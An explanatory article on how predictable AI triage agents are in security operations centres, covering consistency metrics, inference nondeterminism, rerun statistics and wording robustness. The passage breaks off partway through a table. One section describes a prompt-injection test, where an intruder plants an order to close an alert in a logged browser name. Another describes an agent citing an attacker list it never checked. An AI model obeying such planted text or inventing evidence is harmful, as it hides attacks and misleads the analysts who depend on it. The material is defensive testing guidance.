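# Behavioral predictability of AI agents in security operations centers

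## What does it mean for a security agent to be predictable?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Most SOCs operate around the clock. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) puts the typical staff at two to ten people. Some of these teams now give part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that choose and call tools over several steps to complete a task. An agent might search the logs, look up who owns an account, and then use another program to disconnect a machine from the network.

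Behavioral predictability is how well an operator can say in advance which actions an agent will and will not take in a given situation. Operators want to know this before they let an agent close alerts or act on live machines. They can't find out by reading the agent's instructions, because the model chooses its steps as it works.

### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose someone logs in to a company's finance server at 2:14 on a Sunday morning. They use an accountant's correct password, but from a country where the accountant has never logged in. The server records the login, and a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects and searches the company's security logs, checks the record against its rules. A rule about unfamiliar countries raises an alert.

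The next step is triage, in which someone decides whether to close the alert as benign or pass it on for deeper investigation. In many SOCs, junior "tier-1" analysts do this. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) reports observations of such analysts in a commercial SOC and points out that they control which alerts their senior colleagues ever consider. For the finance login, an analyst would want to know whether the accountant is travelling, whether the address belongs to the company's own remote-access service, and what happened in the session after login. Most alerts are harmless, but often only a local fact, such as a travel booking, shows whether a particular one is. If the facts point to a stolen password, the analyst escalates, which means passing the alert or a proposed action to another human.

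Containment is any action that limits an attack. Disabling an accountant's login locks out one employee, while isolating the finance server from the network stops the company from paying anyone.

Conventional automation already does some of this. A playbook is a sequence of response steps that engineers write in advance. Ordinary software, known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), runs the steps when a specified event occurs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives isolating the source of an event as an example of such a step. A playbook for the finance server might disable any account that logs in from a new country and open a ticket. It would do this whether the login came from a thief or from an accountant on a business trip, unless the engineers had included a check of the travel calendar.

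SOCs use agents mainly for triage, where what to check next depends on what the last check found. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) contrasts them with older automation, which processes evidence by a fixed procedure and doesn't search for more when the evidence is insufficient. An agent that receives the finance alert can search the SIEM for the accountant's earlier logins, read the result, search again for other activity from the same address, and then close or escalate the alert. Some agents can also contain threats. *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?*, from the security vendor Kaspersky, reports that practitioners have had success with agents that gather context and filter out noise, but that very few organizations have seen a meaningful return from letting agents decide and respond alone.

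### Consistent, accurate, predictable

Determinism means that the same input always produces the same output, as it generally does in playbooks. A deterministic program can still be unpredictable to its operator. Rerunning the finance alert would give the same verdict, but changing one digit of the address could flip it. A SOC seldom receives exactly the same alert twice, so the operator needs to foresee how the agent will behave on the next suspicious login. An agent's output can also vary in ways that make no difference to anyone.

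Suppose the password was stolen, so the right verdict is to escalate, and three agents each investigate the login ten times.

One of the agents closes the alert on all ten runs. Each time it searches for other activity from the foreign address, finds none, and concludes that nothing is wrong, even though an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent is completely consistent, but it is wrong every time. This mistake is realistic. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts from a replayed attack. When the agents' searches for surrounding activity came back empty, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

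An erratic agent, run ten times on the same alert, escalates it seven times and closes it three times. Its majority verdict is correct, and its average accuracy over many alerts could be respectable. But the company runs the agent only once on Sunday morning, so there is a three in ten chance that it wrongly closes the alert.

The remaining agent escalates every time but words its ten reports differently. Some open with the country, some with the hour, and one is a full page long. Software that compared the texts would mark the agent as unstable, but the analyst on call would see the same decision ten times. For most purposes, that makes it the most predictable agent of the three that anyone would want to use.

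Researchers measure several properties that bear on all this, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

| Property | What it measures | On the finance-server login |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the verdict is right across many alerts | The agent escalates stolen passwords and closes business trips |
| Outcome consistency | How often repeated runs on the same input end in the same result | Ten runs, ten escalations |
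| Trajectory consistency | How similar the sequences of tool calls are across repeated runs | Every run checks the travel calendar, then earlier logins, then later activity |
| Prompt robustness | How well performance holds when instructions are reworded without a change of meaning | "Decide whether to escalate this" and "Does a human need to see this?" work equally well |
| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right | Of all verdicts given at 90% confidence, nine in ten prove right |

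Most of this vocabulary comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University paper that draws on safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change, for instance when a tool times out, a log format changes or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent can recognize when it is likely to fail. Safety concerns how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

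The Princeton measure of "predictability" is much narrower than the definition at the start of this section. It covers only whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its success, so an agent can be predictable in one sense and not the other. The agent that always closes the finance alert with 95% confidence does very badly on the Princeton measure, yet an operator who had watched it for a week could forecast every verdict it gives on such logins. The erratic agent would do rather well if it reported low confidence on only the three runs it got wrong, even though nobody could say beforehand which runs those would be. Behavioral predictability therefore draws on consistency and robustness as much as on confidence. From here on, "predictability" has the broader meaning, and "calibration" means the match between confidence and success.

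Outcome consistency can also miss differences in what an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike. If the agent can only close or escalate an alert, this is the same as checking whether it gives the same verdict each time. That is no longer true once the agent can also take containment actions. Suppose the accountant really was travelling, and the agent disables the account on one run and isolates the server on the next. Both runs fail, so the agent counts as perfectly consistent even though it acted differently each time, which is why a SOC has to compare the actions themselves.

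Trajectories raise a different issue, because an agent can reach the right verdict through a bad investigation. It might justify escalating the finance login by saying that the address appears on a list of known attackers, when it never checked any list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. That seems right for triage, because the agent could just as easily invent the same evidence against an innocent login. The paper also counts a system as reliable when it notices that its evidence is incomplete and hands the case to a human. By that standard, an agent that escalates because it cannot reach the travel calendar is behaving reliably.

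### What a wrong action costs

Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may receive no further review, so if an agent wrongly dismisses one, the attack continues undetected. If the agent closes the finance alert on Sunday morning, whoever has the password keeps it until something else triggers a detection rule. Escalating every alert would not solve the problem, because analysts would again have to read the whole queue.

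Wrongly isolating a system does damage immediately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that automated responses to regular network activity may significantly disrupt service delivery. The warning is about ordinary playbooks, so replacing agents with deterministic software would not remove the risk. However, an engineer can read a playbook before it runs, see that it isolates the finance server for any foreign login, and fix the line. An agent has no such line to read, so the team has to run it to learn what it does.

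The team must also explain both kinds of mistake afterwards. Moosmann and colleagues observe that SOC analysts have to justify their decisions, especially to customers when a decision was wrong. This is harder if an agent gives a different verdict when rerun on the same evidence, because the team can't use the rerun to explain the first verdict. Kaspersky expects autonomous SOCs to struggle with compliance audits because their outputs are often neither reproducible nor explained.

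### The case that only outcomes matter

There is a reasonable argument that much of the concern about predictability is unnecessary. If an agent catches more attacks and blocks fewer legitimate payments than the people it assists, it probably doesn't matter that it searches the logs in a different order from one day to the next. Human analysts vary too, and SOCs have always tolerated that.

The evidence that human analysts vary is solid but limited. Kersten and colleagues had five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations, with two analysts looking at each alert, and found that the order in which they gathered information differed widely. In one investigation, an analyst went back and forth eight times between opening logs and checking an address. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 analysts the same six cases from their own SOC. The analysts classified 83% correctly, but they gave the actual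 cause in only 22 of those 60 correct decisions. All 12 recognized a routine vulnerability scan, but three dismissed a machine that was trying to contact an attacker's control server. An operator who requires an agent to give the right verdict for the right reason every time is asking for more than this team achieved. The standard of correctness is also unsettled. *REFINE* (2026), a study of alert triage, describes triage criteria as shifting over time and cites interviews from 2019 in which SOC managers and analysts disagreed with each other.

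Still, these studies compare people with one another. Neither measures how often one analyst would reverse a verdict if given the same alert again, which is a closer parallel to rerunning an agent. The 12 analysts also worked in one SOC and had about five minutes per case.

Scale also weakens the comparison. A tired analyst misjudges one alert at a time, whereas Kaspersky points out that a single error in a fully autonomous SOC could trigger harmful actions on hundreds or thousands of machines. The analysts on a team of 12 also have different blind spots. If an intruder sets off several alerts over a weekend, different people may handle them, and one may notice what another missed. An agent that always closes alerts for logins like the one on the finance server will close every such alert the intruder sets off. The outcomes-only camp is right that consistency is worth having only when someone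 has checked what the agent does consistently.

An accuracy score does not settle whether an agent is predictable, though that camp supposes it does. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ in a way that matters greatly to the team running them. If one always fails on logins through a particular remote-access service, the team can send those logins to a human and trust the agent with the rest. If the other fails on a different tenth of the alerts each time, the team cannot tell in advance which alerts to send to a human.

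The argument is stronger against trajectory consistency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always repeats the same sequence of actions may be easier to audit but less adaptive. An investigator should change course when the evidence changes. It seems sensible for a SOC to be strict about consistency in verdicts and containment but fairly relaxed about the order of searches, provided the agent makes the checks that the verdict depends on.

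### Advising and acting unattended

How predictable a security agent must be depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They give the example of coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

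On the finance server, the erratic agent might recommend isolation on some runs and not on others. If it only advises, the analyst on duty checks the travel calendar for a booking and decides, so a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. If the same agent has permission to isolate machines while everyone is asleep, each bad run either leaves an intruder connected or halts the payments.

Kaspersky reports two drawbacks of human review. Analysts who distrust an agent's findings often collect and analyze the same data again, and waiting for approval gives up the speed that made agents attractive. It describes one compromise in which a language model investigates but deterministic code handles high-impact steps, such as isolating a machine. An action gate applies this principle by using ordinary code with fixed rules to allow, block or escalate an agent's proposed action. The deployment requirement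 sets how much consistency each type of action needs.

Closing alerts is riskier to automate than it looks. Nobody calls to report a wrongly closed alert, as an accountant would if the agent disabled their account by mistake. Even an agent that only recommends closure is, in practice, acting unattended if the analyst accepts two hundred of its recommendations an hour.

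## Why do reruns of the same alert differ, and how many reruns are enough?

The erratic agent in the finance-server example escalated the same login on seven runs and closed it on three, even though the alert and instructions hadn't changed. The difference can come from the random choice of words, from rounding in the model's arithmetic, or from tools that return different results. When an agent works in several steps, a small early difference can lead to a different verdict. Operators can remove some of this variation, but they have to measure the rest.

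### How identical inputs diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model has read the finance alert and a few search results, and the probabilities are 70% for "escalate" and 30% for "close". About seven out of ten runs would then choose "escalate".

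A setting called temperature controls how strongly random sampling favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable. But Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, have no temperature setting that users can change.

Outputs vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

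Reruns differ because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's logits come from very long sums, and a server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for the batch's size. When more customers are using the server, the additions happen in a different order and the logits shift slightly. If the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, the shift can change which one the model picks.

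Reruns of the same alert can differ because the server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the server gives identical results whenever the whole batch is identical, so the older explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. A SOC can't control who else is using the server, so it still sees varying output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses.

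Reruns can also differ because an agent reads live systems. If a team reruns the finance alert ten minutes later, the SIEM may contain session logs that had not arrived the first time, or somebody may have added the foreign address to a list of known attackers. The agent should respond to new evidence like this, but it means that two runs on the same alert may have different inputs, and a single tool result can change the outcome. Most of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested took an empty search as reassurance. If the session logs are a minute late, such an agent may close an alert that it would otherwise have escalated.

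These differences compound because everything the agent writes or reads becomes part of the input for its next step. One run might begin by searching for the accountant's name and another by searching for the foreign address. The two searches return different records, which can lead to different next searches. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then developed into different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of overall scores between runs, and one model's success rate fell from 31.4% at its normal temperature to 20.4% at zero.

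### What deterministic inference fixes

Thinking Machines Lab solved the batch problem by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But they ran more slowly. A test workload took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

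The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models, have since added their own deterministic modes, but these do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that servers vary more than batch size. A server may also split a long prompt into chunks or reuse calculations from an earlier request. They define inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler always produce logits that match bit for bit. This definition also covers temperatures above zero, because a saved sampler state makes the random draws repeatable.

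Qin and colleagues tested two attention routines in each program's deterministic mode. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched on every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Turning on a deterministic mode therefore doesn't guarantee matching logits for a particular model. The tests don't show that a SOC's verdicts would have changed, because logits can differ without changing the chosen token. Vosti, the serving program Qin and colleagues built, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

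Deterministic inference is slow, which has limited its use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed determinism, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mainly use deterministic inference for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method that controls batch sizes instead of rewriting every routine, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

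A SOC that accepted that trade-off and got perfect determinism could reproduce Sunday's verdict on Monday, provided it had also stored every tool result. This would help a great deal in explaining a mistake. The SOC would lose the guarantee when it changed its hardware, serving software or model. Deterministic inference is also unrelated to correctness, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

The more serious limitation is that determinism can hide a close decision. If the model would escalate the finance login in 70% of samples, a fixed sampler state gives the same verdict on every rerun, though the next suspicious login may get the other one. Ten identical verdicts in a rerun test would not show the operator how close the decision was. Letting the sampler vary is therefore better for testing, because it shows how often the verdict changes. Determinism is useful afterwards, when someone needs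 to know exactly what the agent did.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Rabanser and colleagues run each task K times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. For T tasks, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where the sum runs over the tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The erratic agent, with p = 0.7, scores only 0.16 on the finance login.

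An agent that gets an alert right nine times out of ten has a consistency score of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, and the chance that eight runs are all right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. So if an intruder sets off eight alerts that the agent finds equally difficult, and the verdicts are independent, the agent will probably get at least one wrong. The chance that two runs disagree is easier to explain to a SOC manager than the consistency score, which, for a single alert with a known success rate p, is 1 minus twice that chance.

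These calculations apply to a single alert with a 90% success rate. An agent with an *average* accuracy of 90% across alerts may be more consistent. If it gets nine alerts in ten right on every run and the tenth wrong on every run, its consistency is 1. Real agents fall between these two cases. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 15.5% on every one of five attempts. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every task, the second figure would have been about 0.5%, so it was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

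A model can also get a high consistency score by failing the same way every time. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a baseline test in which a Gemma model received an alert and the results of an overview query, and returned "benign" for every input. That model would have a perfect outcome consistency of 1 while missing every attack.

Trajectory consistency measures how similar the sequences of actions are across runs. For each pair of runs, Rabanser and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. They divide this edit distance by the length of the longer sequence, average the result over all pairs and tasks, and subtract the average from 1.

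Suppose that in one run on the finance login, the agent checks the travel calendar, then earlier logins, then other activity from the address, and then escalates. In a second run, it checks earlier logins before the calendar but otherwise does the same. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four actions, so their similarity is 0.5. In a third run, the agent skips the calendar but otherwise matches the first run, so the difference is one edit and the similarity is 0.75. The measure gives a better score to the run that left out the most important check than to the run that made all the checks but swapped two of them. A SOC that uses it should separately record whether each required check happened.

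Rabanser and colleagues also compare how often each type of action occurs, ignoring order. Agents score considerably higher on this version of the measure. They tend to choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order.

### The Princeton reruns

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task and the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They used 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, from the benchmark GAIA, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

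Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. These scores are slightly too high because they are based on only five runs. An agent that decided every task by tossing a coin would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five tosses never split evenly. Multiplying (1 − C)/2 by K/(K − 1), where C is the score and K is the number of runs, gives an estimate of how often two fresh runs would disagree. By this estimate, two runs would disagree on about 8% of tasks for the most consistent of the 15 models and about 28% for the least consistent.

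More capable models were not reliably more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Consistency also differed greatly by type of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency, which also includes trajectories and resource use, of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows an outcome consistency of 0.76 on the airline tasks but an accuracy of only 20.5%, so much of that consistency must be repeated failure.

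These scores are not directly comparable with older ones because the formula changed. According to the tracker, the preprint's version gave zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and the tracker has no results for anything later. A SOC has to run its own tests whichever model it uses, because neither benchmark contains security alerts.

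### When the argument names a machine

A tool call has a name, such as "isolate machine", and arguments, such as which machine to isolate. Comparing sequences of tool names ignores the arguments.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how similar tool sequences and arguments were across runs of the same task. Six models each performed 19 office-type tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, ten times per task at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Similarity between sequences of tool names averaged 0.87. Argument consistency, the share of argument values that two runs had in common at each step, averaged 0.69 and fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests.

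Yagubyan also checked whether each run was correct. In the half of the results with more consistent tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, and he concludes that differences in arguments are benign. That was mostly true in his tasks, where agents worded a search differently or changed the format of a date and the lookup worked just as well.

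This conclusion does not apply to containment. Two runs on the finance alert could use the same tools in the same order and both end by isolating a machine, but one could isolate the finance server and the other the accountant's laptop. They would score a perfect 1, although only isolating the server would stop the company from paying its bills.

Argument consistency would not reliably catch this either. Suppose the isolation tool takes a machine name, a duration, a ticket number and a written reason. Two runs that differ only in the machine share three of five distinct values and score 0.6, the same score they would get if they differed only in the wording of the reason. An average over many such calls mixes dangerous differences with trivial ones, and the trivial ones are far more common. Yagubyan's scoring did check some arguments that matter, for example that an email went to the right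 address. For containment, a SOC should require an exact match on the arguments that identify the target and the extent of the action, and ignore differences in free text.

There is also more reason to suspect search arguments in a SOC than in an office, because a search that covers the wrong hour or misspells a machine's name comes back empty, and the agent may then close the alert. A team can compare the searches in its own records of runs that escalated and runs that closed, to check whether harmless-looking differences between searches cause many changed verdicts.

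Yagubyan recommends a lightweight monitor that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference run, because 60% of first differences appeared there. That share seems less impressive given that easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and hard ones 3.0, which left few later steps where runs could diverge. A containment call normally comes at the end of an investigation, after the two calls this monitor compares.

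### Steady averages, changing verdicts

Vendors and researchers often rerun a whole benchmark and report that the average score barely moved, but this does not show that the individual verdicts are stable.

The clearest counterexample comes from vulnerability detection. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel et al., 2026) tested six models on the code of four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. Each model reviewed every plugin with five different prompts in each of three rounds, which produced 360 reports in total. Qwen 3.5 found the known vulnerability in 7 of its 20 attempts (35%) in every round, but only half of the 20 combinations of prompt and plugin had the same outcome in all three rounds.

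The other models ranged from 50% to 95% on this measure, with GPT-5.4 at 85% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, but its detection rates imply that it missed the vulnerability every time in ten of the 20 combinations.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Skills are packages of instructions and code that users add to AI agents, and the paper tests tools that scan them for malicious content. It ran four scanners that use a language model three times each on seven datasets. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills a scanner catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The standard deviation of the score was no more than 0.02 in 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and dataset. One scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, had a standard deviation of 0.011 on a collection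 of real-world skills, but its verdict changed between runs on 31.9% of them. A simpler scanner that makes a single call to the model changed its verdict on only 2.4% of the same collection. The two scanners differ in other ways too, but the contrast is consistent with differences compounding over several steps.

Open-ended searches vary even more than verdicts. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent ran the same scan for software vulnerabilities ten times and reported between 125 and 147 findings each time. The scans produced 243 distinct findings in total, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 appeared in only one. On average, three scans found about three quarters of the total. If alert investigations vary in the same way, one run may miss evidence that the next would have found.

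Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built *SIR-Bench*, a benchmark of 794 cases, at Amazon Web Services (AWS). They made the cases by replaying 129 patterns from real incident records, with variations, in controlled cloud environments. Their investigation agent recognized 97.1% of the 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 benign cases. These are averages over ten runs spread across two weeks, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points depending on the metric.

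A spread that small doesn't show that the agent reaches the same verdict on a case every time. Suppose an agent decided each case by a fresh random draw, with a 97.1% chance of being right on an attack and a 73.4% chance on a benign case. Its spreads would be about the size of those that AWS reports, because chance errors cancel out over hundreds of cases. The standard deviation of its score would be √(0.971 × 0.029 / 475), or about 0.8 points, on the attacks, and √(0.734 × 0.266 / 319), or about 2.5 points, on the benign cases.

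The AWS agent missed about 14 of the 475 attacks per run. If it missed the same 14 each time, the total missed over ten runs would also be 14. If its verdicts were instead drawn independently on each run, about 121 attacks would be missed at least once in ten runs, and two runs would disagree on 39% of the benign cases. The real agent is probably somewhere between these extremes, since some cases are easier than others. We can't tell where from the averages, but we could if AWS reported how often the verdict on each case changed between runs.

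An average can sometimes be steady enough across reruns to suggest that the individual results are steady too. *SOCpilot* (2026) tests whether incident-response plans written by language models comply with policy. Over three reruns on 200 incidents, the share of plans with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%, a difference of one incident. If every incident had the same independent chance of a violation on each rerun, the three shares would be this close only about 3% of the time, so most of the violations probably recurred on the same incidents. Counting the incidents whose verdict changed between reruns would still be simpler and more convincing.

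In SIR-Bench, one security engineer from a group of five labeled each case and a second reviewed it. They agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). Like the earlier studies of analysts, this compares two people, so it is not a standard for how often an agent should agree with itself. A reviewer who can see the first label may also be inclined to accept it. The figure is more useful for interpreting an agent's apparent errors. If experienced engineers initially disagree on about 6% of cases, some of those errors will really be disputes about the label.

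### How many reruns are enough?

Ten correct verdicts in ten runs of the same alert don't rule out a substantial failure rate. If the agent fails on that alert with probability f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out with 95% confidence. That rate is about 26% for ten runs. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

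| Runs without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

So ten clean runs are compatible with an agent that gets the alert wrong one time in four. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to show a failure rate below 1% would need around 470 runs instead of 300.

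A few reruns will also often miss an unstable alert. If the agent gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, two runs have an 18% chance of disagreeing, and five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one disagreement. You would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing both verdicts. The five runs in the Princeton protocol are enough to estimate average consistency over many tasks, but not to establish that the agent is consistent on any one of them.

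If a SOC reruns one important alert 300 times, it can bound the agent's failure rate on that alert, but it learns very little about how the agent will handle the next one. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of alert, perhaps logins through a particular remote-access service, which makes up 10% of alerts, and always handles the rest correctly. If the team picks one alert at random and reruns it 300 times, there is a 90% chance that it will see 300 successes and conclude that failures are rarer than 1%. If it instead runs the agent once on each of 300 randomly chosen alerts, it will see about 30 failures.

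The error in an accuracy estimate comes partly from which alerts the team happened to choose and partly from random variation between runs of the same alert. Testing more alerts reduces both parts, while repeating alerts reduces only the second. But without repeats, the team can't tell whether the agent fails on an alert every time or only sometimes, and it needs to know this to decide what to do about the failure. A sensible compromise is to run a large and varied set of alerts two to five times each, then rerun the alerts whose verdicts differed and those where a mistake would do the most harm. The team can then apply the 3/n rule to the number of different alerts, counting an alert as a success only if all its runs succeeded.

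A large set of alerts may contain little variety. The 794 cases in SIR-Bench are variations on 129 patterns, differing in details such as resource names, regions and times. If an agent treats all variations of a pattern the same way, the n in the 3/n rule is closer to 129 than 794. A SOC that tests an agent on its last 1,000 alerts may get even less variety, because a few noisy detection rules could have produced most of them. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, two rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The sample had only two examples of privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains extra permissions, so an agent could do very well on those 220 alerts and remain almost untested on that type of attack.

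The runs also need to be independent. Three hundred runs in one quiet hour share the same server load and tool results, so they miss some of the variation the agent will meet in practice. Spreading the runs over different days, as AWS did, captures more of it. If the tools are live, the team should save the tool results from each run, because otherwise it can't tell whether a changed verdict came from the model or from the evidence.

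More reruns can't make up for unreliable labels. If every label were correct, 300 clean results would be enough to show that an agent wrongly closes fewer than 1% of attack alerts. But if two of the team's own analysts would disagree about 6% of those alerts, the test can't distinguish a 1% failure rate from labeling mistakes. To test a requirement that strict, the team needs cases where it knows the truth for certain, which teams usually get by carrying out the attacks themselves.

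## Does the agent act the same when the wording changes?

Rerunning an agent on the same alert shows how much its behavior varies when the input stays the same, but in a working SOC the input changes. An engineer rewrites a sentence in the agent's instructions, a software update renames a field in the logs, or an intruder types a message to the agent into a login form. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning shouldn't change what the agent does, and neither should renaming a field. The intruder's message is evidence about the intruder, so it may change the agent's conclusion, but the agent should never obey it.

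In *TrustJev*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) build a small decision model around this distinction. In their example, a company approves fee refunds of up to $5 and sends larger requests to manual review. The decision should change if a customer asks for $3 instead of $10, but a $200 request should still go to review even if the customer adds an order to skip the checks. A SOC can test its agent the same way.

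### One login, seven versions

Suppose the team has saved everything the agent saw about the finance login, including a travel calendar with no booking. The password was stolen, so the right action is to escalate. The team can edit the case and see whether the agent's action changes when it should.

| What the team changes | Correct action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Escalate |
| It rewords the instructions without changing their meaning | Escalate |
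| It reorders and renames the log fields and uses another date format | Escalate |
| It puts an order to close the alert in the browser name | Escalate |
| It puts a claim that the accountant is on a business trip in the browser name | Escalate |
| It adds the business trip to the travel calendar | Close |
| It adds the trip to the calendar and the order to the browser name | Escalate |

The browser name appears here because an attacker can change it to any text. A browser sends its name with every request, and the server copies it into the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about file names and request parameters in cloud storage, and concludes that a log is an untrusted input once a language model reads it.

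The calendar entry is a control, because without it an agent that escalates every alert would get a perfect score. The claim about the trip appears in both the browser name, which an intruder could have written, and the calendar, which only the company could have written. The agent should believe only the calendar. In the last version the trip is real, but a human should still review the alert because a traveling accountant has no reason to send instructions to an AI agent.

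### Checking that two wordings mean the same

An agent that changes its verdict when an instruction is reworded may be following its instructions correctly. "Escalate unless you can confirm that the login is legitimate" and "Escalate if you find evidence that the login is malicious" seem similar and lead to the same verdict when the evidence is clear. But if every search comes back empty, the agent should escalate under the first instruction and close the alert under the second.

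Someone who knows the work has to check each paraphrase. The reviewer can ask whether the two wordings would lead a careful analyst to act differently on any alert. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what else has to stay constant: the task or scoring rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the model's reasoning level and the scoring method.

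Language models can do much of the paraphrasing. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), one model rewrote 285 test questions and two others judged the results, which left 262. The researchers then read 50 paraphrases and found none that changed the meaning. By the 3/n rule, up to about 6% of the paraphrases could still change the meaning, so a SOC with only five wordings should read all of them.

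Tool descriptions need particular care when reworded. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used a model to rate how closely paraphrases matched the original meaning on a five-point scale. Rewritten user requests averaged 5.00, but rewritten descriptions of tool parameters averaged 4.72. If a tool isolates machines, a slightly vaguer description of its "target" parameter could lead the agent to isolate the wrong one.

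### Wording or chance?

The team then runs each wording several times, because the verdict may change from run to run even when the wording stays the same. Suppose two agents investigate the original finance login ten times under each of five wordings.

| Wording | Agent A: escalations in 10 runs | Agent B: escalations in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 7 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 9 | 6 |
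| Paraphrase 3 | 2 | 7 |
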